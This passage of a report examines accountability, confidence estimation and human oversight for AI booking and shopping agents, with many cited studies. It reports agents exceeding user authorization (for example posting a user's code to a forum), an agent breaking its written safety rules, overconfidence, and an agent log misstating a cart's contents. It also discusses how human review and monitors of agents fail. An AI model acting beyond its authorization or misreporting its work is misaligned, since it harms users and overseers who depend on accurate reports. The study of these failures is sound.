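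The seven entries for the hotel booking would probably be spread over several companies. The agent's operator has the user's words, the agent's interpretation of them and any checks. The platform knows which version of its recommender produced the list, and the payment company has the charge. The user may have only a chat window and a confirmation email. Solozobov argues that because records are scattered in this way, agent systems can't fully supply any of the six parts of a proper decision record, whereas a system with fixed rules can supply five. This is one researcher's assessment of typical designs, not a measurement.

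The company whose agent misread the request therefore holds the best evidence of the mistake. A court might order it to disclose the log, but hardly anyone will sue over $90. The company could instead send the user a receipt with the original request, the agent's reading of it, the listed price and the final price. If the receipt also included the latest code from the hash chain, the company could not later rewrite the log undetected. Combining several companies' partial logs is harder, and Nian and colleagues list it as an open problem.

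Detailed logs also create a privacy risk. A hotel request can reveal when someone will be away from home and who is traveling with them, and EU data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need. As a compromise, the company can keep only a hash of the user's message in the shared log and leave the message with the user. In a dispute, the user produces the message and anyone can check that it matches the hash. The company should add a random string to the message before hashing it, or someone could guess a short request and test the guess against the hash. Nian and colleagues mention hashing, redaction and selective recording as options, but do not establish which would preserve enough detail for an audit. AP2 requires agents to show merchants and payment companies only the parts of an open mandate that they need.

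Trade secrets make a biased ranking harder to investigate than the missing fee. The platform can show that it listed the hotel at $380 without revealing how it ranks hotels, but somebody would have to examine the ranking system to find out whether it favored the platform's partners. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about an automated credit check, the EU's highest court held that a company cannot refuse an explanation simply by citing trade secrets. The company must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. This ruling, like the court's *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores, would do little to help the hotel guest.

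### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that companies and authorities can identify risks and monitor the systems' operation. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers.

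These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems in sensitive areas listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in regulated products such as elevators, they apply from August 2, 2028. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, gives both dates.

These rules will almost certainly not cover an ordinary shopping or booking agent, because consumer purchases are not on the Act's list. The list does include some related systems, such as AI that assesses risks and sets prices for health insurance, but probably not an agent that helps a customer choose a policy. People who use AI for personal purposes do not count as deployers under the Act, so a consumer would have no duty to keep logs.

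Even if the hotel agent were high-risk, a company could comply with Article 12 and still be unable to explain the booking. For most systems, the article describes what the logs are for but does not list the fields they must contain. It does not specifically require the user's original words or the ranked list as the agent received it. Without those two entries, nobody could establish that the agent misread the request or that the platform left out the fee.

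## Estimating delegation confidence and deciding when to act on it

A decision trace helps only after the agent has spent the money. If the agent could tell before paying that a booking was probably wrong, it could stop and ask the user. This is why Abdollahpouri and colleagues want agents to estimate their delegation confidence, which can be written as a probability:

p = P(the booking satisfies the user's preferences and constraints | everything the agent has seen).

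The vertical bar means "given". *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a coding agent's confidence as the probability of completing a task given the information available at the time. The estimate should therefore change during a booking. It can reasonably be high when the platform lists a suitable room at $380, but it should drop to almost zero once the checkout page shows $440 against a limit of $400.

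Delegation confidence applies to the whole task, so it can be lower than confidence in any single step. Suppose a booking takes 20 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right regardless of the others, and any wrong step ruins the result. The booking then has only an 82% chance of being right (0.99^20).

### The parts of the estimate

For the hotel booking, p depends on three things. The numbers here are invented.

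| What has to go right | Probability | What to do if it is doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the request correctly | 0.95 | Ask the user |
| The platform's data are correct | 0.90 | Check the price elsewhere |
| The agent chooses and pays correctly | 0.97 | Check the booking again |

Multiplying the three numbers gives p = 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.97, or about 0.83. The separate numbers are more useful than their product because they suggest different remedies. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out that an ambiguous request calls for asking the user, whereas a missing fact calls for looking it up.

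The multiplication is exact if each probability is conditional on the earlier parts going right and the booking succeeds only when all three parts go right. The hotel example breaks the second condition because, if the platform leaves out a fee, the agent can notice the higher total at checkout and book elsewhere. If it catches 80% of bad prices this way, bad data ruin only 2% of bookings instead of 10%, and p rises to 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.90.

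The probabilities can also be linked. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent with two steps that both depend on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so multiplying gives 1/4. But if both steps succeed on heads, the true probability is 1/2, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it is 0. For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

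p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)].

This matters little for three parts that each usually succeed. If their overall success rates are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.97 and no failure can be repaired later, p must lie between 0.82 and 0.90 however the parts are linked. It matters more over long runs. If each of 50 steps succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that all succeed is 61% if the steps are independent, but could be anywhere from 50% to 99% if they are not.

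Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, found another problem with multiplying stated confidences. The product predicted success about as well when random numbers replaced the confidences. In the experiment, agents using GPT-5.1 stated their confidence at every step of ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. With three ways of prompting the agent, the product of these confidences ranked a successful run above a failed one 90% to 96% of the time, compared with 92% to 94% for random numbers. Dividing 1 by the number of steps worked best, at 96% to 99%.

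This is because a product of numbers below 1 shrinks with every extra step, and failed runs on ALFWorld tended to be longer, so the score largely measured length. (Matsnev's formula is for a geometric mean, which would depend less on length, but the reported errors fit a plain product.) On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the real confidences scored 78% to 88%, somewhat better than the 71% to 81% for random numbers. On REAL, which imitates 11 real websites, length was hardly any use, and the product did better than chance with only one of the three prompts.

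A score that falls with every step would also be lower for an agent that compares 30 hotels than for one that takes the first. In the *CAVEAT* shopping tests, agents often bought the wrong product because they stopped searching too early, so such a score could be highest for some of the worst purchases.

### When asking is worth the cost

Suppose asking a person to review a booking costs c in time and attention, a wrong booking costs L, and the reviewer catches a share h of wrong bookings. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks, someone pays c for certain, and the errors the reviewer misses still cost (1 − p)(1 − h)L on average. Acting alone is cheaper when

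(1 − p)L < c + (1 − p)(1 − h)L,

which simplifies to

p > 1 − c/(hL).

Let c be $3 and L be the $90 from the hotel example. With a perfect reviewer (h = 1), the agent should act alone only if p is above 0.967. If the reviewer catches half of the errors, the threshold falls to 0.933, because asking prevents fewer errors. At p = 0.83, the agent should ask in both cases. Acting alone would cost $15.30 on average, compared with $10.65 for asking the reviewer who catches half. Asking would be worthwhile even if the reviewer caught only a fifth of the errors.

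The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. Here are three tasks with invented costs and a reviewer who catches half of the errors.

| Task | Cost of asking | Cost of an error | Act alone above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder printer paper | $3 | $5 | Any p |
| Book the hotel | $3 | $90 | 0.933 |
| Choose a health-insurance plan | $20 | $2,000 | 0.980 |

This gives a reason for the role of stakes in the delegation spectrum. Being able to undo an action reduces L, so booking a room with free cancellation has a lower threshold than booking a nonrefundable one, provided that the user notices the mistake in time.

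The rule is a simple case of a general principle from Lin and colleagues, who define the advantage of an intervention as the expected result if someone intervenes minus the expected result if the agent continues. Here that advantage is (1 − p)hL − c, and when it is positive, the agent should ask. Two bookings with the same risk of failure can therefore call for different decisions if a person could fix only one of them.

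The simple rule assumes that p is accurate, that every error costs the same, and that fixing a caught error costs nothing extra. It also assumes that the reviewer never spoils a correct booking, for example by rejecting a good room after misreading the cancellation terms. If that happens to a share s of correct bookings, also at a cost of L, the threshold becomes

(hL − c) / [L(h + s)].

With h = 0.5 and s = 0.02, it falls from 0.933 to 0.897. Even a few such mistakes make a reviewer noticeably less worth asking, because most of the bookings they see are correct.

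A single value of h can also be misleading. Suppose reviewers notice 90% of overcharges but only 10% of missing breakfasts. If the only possible error were a $60 overcharge, the agent should ask whenever p is below 0.944. If it were a $30 missing breakfast, the threshold would be zero, so asking would never be worth the $3 cost. Highlighting the breakfast terms on the approval screen could change this by raising h for that error.

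The rule assumes that one party bears both c and L, but they often fall on different parties. Suppose each interruption costs a travel company $3 because some customers abandon the purchase, and the company bears only $9 of the $90 loss from a wrong booking. With h = 0.5, the company benefits from letting the agent act whenever p is above 0.33. If it owed the full $90, it would set the threshold at 0.933. This is one of the better arguments for holding deployers responsible, since they set the threshold and users usually cannot see it.

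### Calibration and discrimination

An agent can follow this rule only if its estimates are calibrated and discriminate between correct and wrong bookings. Estimates are calibrated if they match how often the agent is right, so that 80% of the bookings it rates as 80% likely to be correct are correct. They discriminate if correct bookings get higher estimates than wrong ones. Suppose two agents estimate their chances of being right on the same five bookings.

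| Booking | Result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 2 | Right | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Right | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | Wrong | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 5 | Wrong | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Agent B is perfectly calibrated, because three of the five bookings are right, but its estimates do not help identify the wrong ones. Agent A is overconfident, with an average estimate of 0.75, but it discriminates fairly well, because the right booking has the higher estimate in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong booking.

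That share, 5/6 or 0.83, is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteric curve), the usual measure of discrimination. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Ties count as half, so agent B scores 0.5. A common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups similar estimates and averages the gap between each group's mean estimate and its success rate. The Brier score reflects both discrimination and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the estimate and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Agent A scores 0.21 and agent B scores 0.24.

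Calibration is the easier of the two to fix. If records show that an agent's "95%" bookings succeed 80% of the time, software can replace 95% with 80%. This correction does not change the ranking of bookings, so it cannot help an agent that gives good and bad bookings the same estimate. With a threshold of 0.933, agent B would ask about every booking.

### Coding agents' estimates of their own success

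Kaddour and colleagues tested both qualities on 100 software tasks that typically required changes to several files. One agent attempted the task, and a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before, during or after the work. The estimating agent could read files but not run tests. In one version of the review after the work, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

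| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual success** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |
| Estimate before starting | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After finishing | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

After finishing the tasks, Gemini predicted a 77% success rate but achieved 22%. The estimates were also poor at separating successes from failures, with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.58 for the ordinary final review and 0.53 to 0.64 before any work had begun. Seeing the finished code apparently did not help, perhaps because plausible-looking code raised the reviewer's confidence, but with 100 tasks the differences are too small to be sure.

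Confidence estimates usually fell while the agents worked, by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. A fallback that stopped an agent whenever its confidence dropped would therefore interrupt successful runs nearly as often as failed ones.

Looking for bugs helped in some cases. In one task, an identifier had to appear in a library site's search results. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line change and estimated an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that later code would still leave the identifier out and estimated 25%. The change failed. This kind of mistake could easily cause the missing hotel fee.

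The average effect, however, depended on the model. The instruction lowered GPT's estimates by 11 points for successes and 12 points for failures, so it made GPT less optimistic without making it better at spotting failures. A statistical correction based on past results would have calibrated GPT far better, with an ECE of 0.01 instead of 0.30. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more for failures than for successes, which suggests a real improvement, but neither result was statistically significant. The bug search also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

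A second prediction from another company's model may add little. For 87% of tasks, all three models made the same prediction before the work began about whether the agent would succeed, and they were right in only 13% of those cases.

### Confidence at the end of a search

Results are better on other tasks. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models to research difficult questions, mostly by searching the web, and to state their confidence at every step. The confidence the agents stated at the end had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal the researchers tested exceeded 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70.

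The researchers attribute this to agents often abandoning one line of search and trying another. On one set of questions, agents changed direction at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average. An agent's confidence in an approach it later drops is weak evidence of whether its final answer is right.

The contrast with the coding tests may have several causes. The research agents judged their own answers after reading the evidence, while Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could not run the code they were judging. A booking agent is more like the research agents in this respect, because it can read the final price and terms itself.

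This timing also suits purchases because the agent can wait until checkout to estimate p, after it has chosen a hotel and seen the total but before it has paid. Stopping there wastes a few minutes of searching. An agent that spends money or sends messages earlier in the task would have to rely on its much weaker early estimates.

### Training an agent to predict failure

Developers can also train an agent to estimate its chances. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for confidence that matched the final outcome of the task instead of the correctness of the current step. The main version of the reward was

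1 − (c − Y)²,

where c is the stated confidence (not the cost of asking) and Y is 1 if the task eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. This is 1 minus the squared error used in the Brier score. On average, the model earns most by stating the true probability. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time, stating 0.7 earns an average of 0.79, while always stating 1 earns 0.70.

The AUROC rose from 0.46, slightly worse than chance, to 0.85 on WebShop, from 0.52 to 0.68 on ALFWorld, and from 0.58 to 0.72 on TextWorld, a set of text-based games. But these figures come from recorded runs of the untrained model, so the trained model was judging actions it had not taken. When Hathidara tried to repeat the WebShop result with a live agent, the agent succeeded too rarely to allow a conclusion.

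Length again explained part of the result. A formula that used only the step's position in the run and the length of the agent's output had an AUROC of 0.80 on WebShop, and it beat the trained confidence in the other two environments. After Hathidara removed the influence of both features, the trained confidence still scored 0.81 on WebShop, so the model had learned something beyond them.

To examine what the model had learned, Hathidara then trained live agents on ALFWorld and had them attempt the same tasks several times. An agent's confidence might be useful because it is lower on difficult tasks, or because it is lower when the current attempt is going badly. Hathidara separated these explanations by comparing average confidence between tasks, then comparing confidence in successful and failed attempts at the same task.

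Training raised the AUROC between tasks in the first three steps from 0.83 to between 0.85 and 0.90, depending on the reward, although only one of the four increases was statistically significant. Within tasks, the AUROC started at 0.61 and did not detectably improve. The trained agents also ranked tasks better at the very first step, before they had received any feedback, because they had mainly learned during training which tasks they would fail. On TextWorld, training did improve early comparisons between attempts at the same task, so the limit may not apply everywhere.

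Calibration also improved, with the ECE falling from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. But average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, which means much of the improvement came from learning how rarely the agent succeeded.

If booking agents behave in the same way, one might learn that hotels with complicated fees often cause trouble but fail to notice that it has dropped breakfast from a particular request. Its estimates would help a company decide which kinds of booking to delegate, but would be less useful for triggering human review, because careless and careful bookings of the same kind would get similar estimates.

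### Evidence from the whole run

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) estimates confidence from the probabilities that a language model assigns to each word or piece of a word as it writes, rather than from the agent's own statement. Its method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), summarizes a run in 48 numbers, such as the model's certainty at the first and last steps, how much that certainty varied within a step, and the number of steps. A simple statistical model then learns from past runs how these numbers relate to success.

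HTC did better than stated confidence on all three of the question sets the researchers highlight.

| Questions | ECE, stated | ECE, HTC | AUROC, stated | AUROC, HTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

The last row shows that calibration can improve much more than discrimination. HTC almost eliminated the calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam but ranked right answers above wrong ones only slightly better than the agents' own stated confidence did. A company could trust HTC's average estimate and still have trouble choosing which answers to review.

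HTC can work with a few hundred past runs, which a travel company could easily collect, but it also needs word probabilities, which many commercial providers do not share. The models in these tests, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, are now old.

Signals inside the model may be better still. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) compared HTC with methods that read the internal activations of three small open coding models. An internal method had the highest AUROC in each of the nine combinations of model and task, with scores from 0.70 to 0.84. For the largest model's database queries, for example, HTC scored 0.74 and the best internal method scored 0.84.

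Only a party with access to the model's weights can use such a method. A travel company that rents a closed model must rely mostly on the agent's outputs and actions. The model's provider could supply a better estimate. If internal signals also prove more accurate for purchases, that would strengthen the case for making providers partly responsible for errors their models could have flagged.

### Newer models

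Recent models are still overconfident, some much more than others. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares small models with a much larger one, GLM-5.2, on command-line tasks, with each model estimating its chance of success before starting. On two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points, while the small Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38 and 41. A deployer that chooses a small model to save money may therefore get less reliable confidence estimates as well as more errors.

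Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested how well newer models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, estimate how long their own work takes. The agents mostly predicted that a task would take longer than it did. Their estimates after finishing depended heavily on time cues in the record of the run. When the researchers removed those cues, the typical error grew fivefold for GPT-5.6 Sol and nearly doubled for Fable 5.1. These results cover running time rather than success, so they do not show how well the newest models would predict a bad purchase. Since overconfidence differs so much from model to model, a deployer needs to compare estimates with results again after every model update.

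### High confidence in a misread request

The studies of confidence in success all use tasks with a known standard, such as tests that a finished program must pass. An agent that misreads a real user's request judges its success against the wrong goal.

After recording breakfast as optional, the hotel agent finds a room for $380, confirms the total and checks that the room meets every condition on its list. An estimate based on that list could rightly be 0.99, even though the room has no chance of satisfying the user. With that estimate, the agent would not ask at any threshold below 0.99.

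The breakdown of p accounts for this by including a 5% chance of misreading the request, but an agent that takes its reading for granted leaves that out. Before it checks the price, it would estimate 0.90 × 0.97, or 0.87, instead of 0.83. The difference is small on average over many bookings, but it is concentrated in the few where the reading is wrong.

Matsnev proposes asking an agent for two numbers at every step, its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about the request. With a single number, an agent that faces a vague request may choose one interpretation, report high confidence and fail silently. The second number lets the agent report that the user has left something out. The extra work may reduce task success, which fell on average from 28.6% with ordinary confidence prompts to 27.0% with the two-number prompt, which also kept the earlier estimates in the agent's history.

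This would help with "find me a shirt", which doesn't specify a color or size. It would probably not help with the hotel request, because nothing obvious would lead an agent to report uncertainty about a clear sentence it has misread.

Training may not solve the problem either. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. On questions similar to the training data, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. On other subjects, it tracked how consistently they gave the same answer. A model that records breakfast as optional every time could therefore have high confidence because it is consistent, even if it is wrong.

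A bug-hunting reviewer could catch the mistake, but only if it received the user's original words and not just the agent's list of conditions.

Companies would also have trouble finding out how often their agents misread requests. A travel company does not know whether each booking satisfied the guest, so it might count every booking without a complaint as a success. If 170 of 1,000 bookings are wrong and guests report 40% of the errors, the company would record 68 failures and a success rate of 93.2%, although the true rate is 83%. An agent trained to match those records could be perfectly calibrated against them and still be about 10 points too confident. The company could get better data by comparing a random sample of bookings with the guests' original requests and asking the guests about anything the requests left open.

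## Whether returning control to people prevents errors

A human fallback prevents an error only if the agent asks before making the mistake and the person then decides better than the agent would have. Suppose 17 of every 100 bookings would be wrong, the agent asks for help with half of those, and the person catches 40% of the errors they review. The fallback then prevents about 3 of the 17 errors (17 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 3.4). Recent studies, mostly of coding agents rather than shopping agents, have measured both the share of errors that agents ask about and the share of reviewed errors that people catch, and both are often low.

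### How often agents ask before acting

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests how ten models from five families decide when to check with the user. Each of the 156 short scenarios contains an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Asking for permission and requesting a fact are separate options because an agent may know everything about a file and still need approval to delete it.

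Most of the scenarios form 48 matched pairs. The two scenarios in each pair differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether someone can undo it, or who will see the result. In one pair, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files. The agent could reasonably move a thumbnail image to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days. Deleting it permanently is a bigger step, although the user's request is the same.

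Three computer science students labeled the scenarios, and the majority view served as the reference. They agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.54 on whether to act and 0.44 on which of the four responses to choose. When to ask is therefore partly a matter of opinion, and a low score does not always mean that a model was wrong. Still, the models differed widely, with GPT-5.6 Sol choosing to act in 54.8% of the cases where the majority would not have, compared with 20.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

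Pochampally found three gaps between a model's score and its behavior. One is that a model can agree with people without responding to what matters. A simple keyword rule, which Pochampally wrote after seeing the scenarios, agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did. But the rule's decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs (19%), while the models responded as expected in 46% to 71% of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students more than any other model did, yet its decisions didn't change in any of the 12 pairs that varied the stakes.

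Another gap comes from the wording of the question. Presenting the same decisions in five equivalent ways changed how often GPT-OSS-20B chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points, but the change was only 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8.

The third gap matters most for a fallback. Every model asked less often when it had to do the task itself than when it judged someone else's proposal. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgments but in only 4.2% of the runs where it did the same tasks with tools. The experiment does not explain the drop, because in the runs with tools the model also had to construct its own action and received no reminder about permission. But a booking agent works under much the same conditions, so a travel company that tests its agent with a questionnaire could badly overestimate how often the agent will consult customers.

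*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents go beyond what the user allowed. Its benchmark, AuthorizationBench, has 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent also posts the user's code there from the user's account. The researchers ran every task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools).

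The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across setups. More reasoning made almost no difference. In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%).

Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, but it is still a correlation because the agents chose when to ask. The 14.0% is also discouraging because the simulated user was always available and refused every proposal that went beyond the agent's authority. A real user who answers late or approves without reading would probably prevent fewer violations.

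### Fixed triggers and confidence triggers

Models do much better when a written rule determines whether to ask. Pochampally tested three models on such cases, and their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy when they should act and when they should ask) ranged from 97.3% to 100%. All six errors were unnecessary questions. The models seem to struggle mainly with working out when an ambiguous instruction calls for a question, and a fixed trigger such as "ask before paying more than $400" removes that difficulty.

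In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that a policy should define high-impact actions and attach the definition to particular tools, so that the model doesn't have to guess from the wording of a request. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven model families, software-enforced checks blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, and 75% to 92% of the authorized scenarios remained usable.

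It matters that software enforces the trigger for returning control to a person. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) distinguishes approval steps built into the software around the agent from those that exist only as instructions. PocketOS's agent broke its written safety rules, but a payment service that refuses charges above $400 does so even if the agent ignores its instructions.

However, a fixed trigger misses any mistake that breaks no listed rule, such as booking a cheap, refundable room without the required breakfast. Adding a rule to ask before dropping a requirement would not help, because the agent has not identified breakfast as one.

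Fixed triggers can also produce too many questions, depending on the kind of work. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that only a tiny fraction of actions were irreversible in Anthropic's study of its own agents. A trigger for irreversible actions would therefore rarely interrupt anyone in that setting. The same trigger would interrupt users much more if a booking agent often chose nonrefundable rooms.

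A confidence trigger can respond to cases that no rule anticipated. In *Safety Sentry*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to review each proposed action and decide whether to execute it, ask a person or refuse. A deployer can adjust one threshold to make the model ask more often in, for example, a medical records system than in a personal notebook. The strongest general-purpose models they tested chose correctly only about 70% to 73% of the time. Some avoided unnecessary questions mainly by skipping necessary ones. DeepSeek-V3 asked about 3.7% of the actions it should have carried out, but carried out more than 57% of those it should have asked about.

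Better selection of cases for human review saves reviewers' time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%, probably because the second system's uncertainty predicted its errors better.

On this evidence, the best arrangement uses fixed triggers for risks that software can recognize, such as a charge over the budget, and lets a confidence estimate prompt further questions in other cases. The estimate should not be able to cancel a fixed trigger, because agents are often overconfident.

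### How often users approve

The most detailed usage data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for a long time asked for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. Users approved 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But they are clearly more willing to object when the agent presents a plan, which they reject 39% of the time.

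Many users had also turned off some or all permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks.

People give agents more freedom as they gain experience. In a separate Anthropic study from February 2026, new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose with experience, as The Decoder reported. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to the copy of Anthropic's text in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). They may be intervening occasionally when something looks wrong instead of approving each step. The data do not show whether this catches more errors, because users may also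 interrupt when they change their minds.

People describe more cautious habits when researchers ask what they would do. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) showed 56 people, mostly engineering students, an AI system's answers to questions about videos. In 58.7% of 392 trials, participants said they would use the AI for a similar task but check its output. They rejected its help in 29.1% and chose full delegation in the remaining 12.2%. They leaned further toward full delegation as the session went on, even after the researchers accounted for their trust in the system.

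People may not make the effort to check. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often skipped the agent's written reasoning because it was too long or took too much attention. One said that following it closely turns a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

### How many errors people catch

To test reviewers directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They caught the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

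An automated check caught 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that it had missed, so adding human review to the check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. In the earlier threshold example, a reviewer had to catch about a fifth of wrong hotel bookings to justify the $3 interruption, so one who caught 13.6% would not justify it.

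These figures may not apply directly to bookings. Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces manual approval. The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, whereas guests care about their money and know whether they want breakfast. The automated check also did less well on real mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, usually because it recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

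Even so, the experiment shows that a click on "approve" is weak evidence that someone noticed what they were approving. A company that uses the click to blame the guest for a missing breakfast risks creating what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave reviewers more time and a clearer task. Each of 36 participants completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of them, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it violated a requirement or failed in an unusual case but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

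Participants repaired 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they still rated their certainty at 4 or 5 out of 5. Experienced programmers did better than beginners, but frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference. The missing breakfast resembles a silent defect, because the booking goes through normally and only a comparison with the original request reveals the mistake.

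Feedback may help people repair silent defects. Participants repaired 27.8% of them in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after seeing the results, although practice could explain part of the gain. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when they completed one correct task in between. These groups are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

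In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to work with a web agent on three tasks at once. The participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and inspect screenshots of its actions. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in an online cart, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to calculate the savings from annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart when there were only two.

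Websites designed to mislead people make supervision harder. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight tasks on manipulative sites by themselves and eight while overseeing Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. Oversight helped them avoid more of the manipulation, but it also narrowed their attention and added mental effort. Participants approved an action by letting a recording of the agent's work continue, which is easier than confirming each action but doesn't distinguish agreement from distraction.

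*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks and indirect measures. None of these studies measures how often guests notice a wrong price or a missing breakfast in a booking they are about to pay for.

### Why attention fades

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to monitor the system and handle its failures. But people are bad at watching for rare events, and without routine practice they lose the skills they need to intervene. They get even less practice when the system is more reliable. The falling catch rate in Anthropic's experiment fits this account, though those testers were answering requests rather than passively monitoring a machine.

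Gomes and McPeak, writing for the coding agent company Cursor in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, similarly conclude that asking people questions too often creates its own safety problem, because they stop reading carefully. Unnecessary questions about a hotel can therefore make a later, necessary question less useful.

One response is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 participants who chose ingredient substitutions to make meals healthier. Some had to decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Participants followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs, called cognitive forcing functions, than with ordinary explanations, but they still followed some. They tended to dislike the designs that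 helped most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

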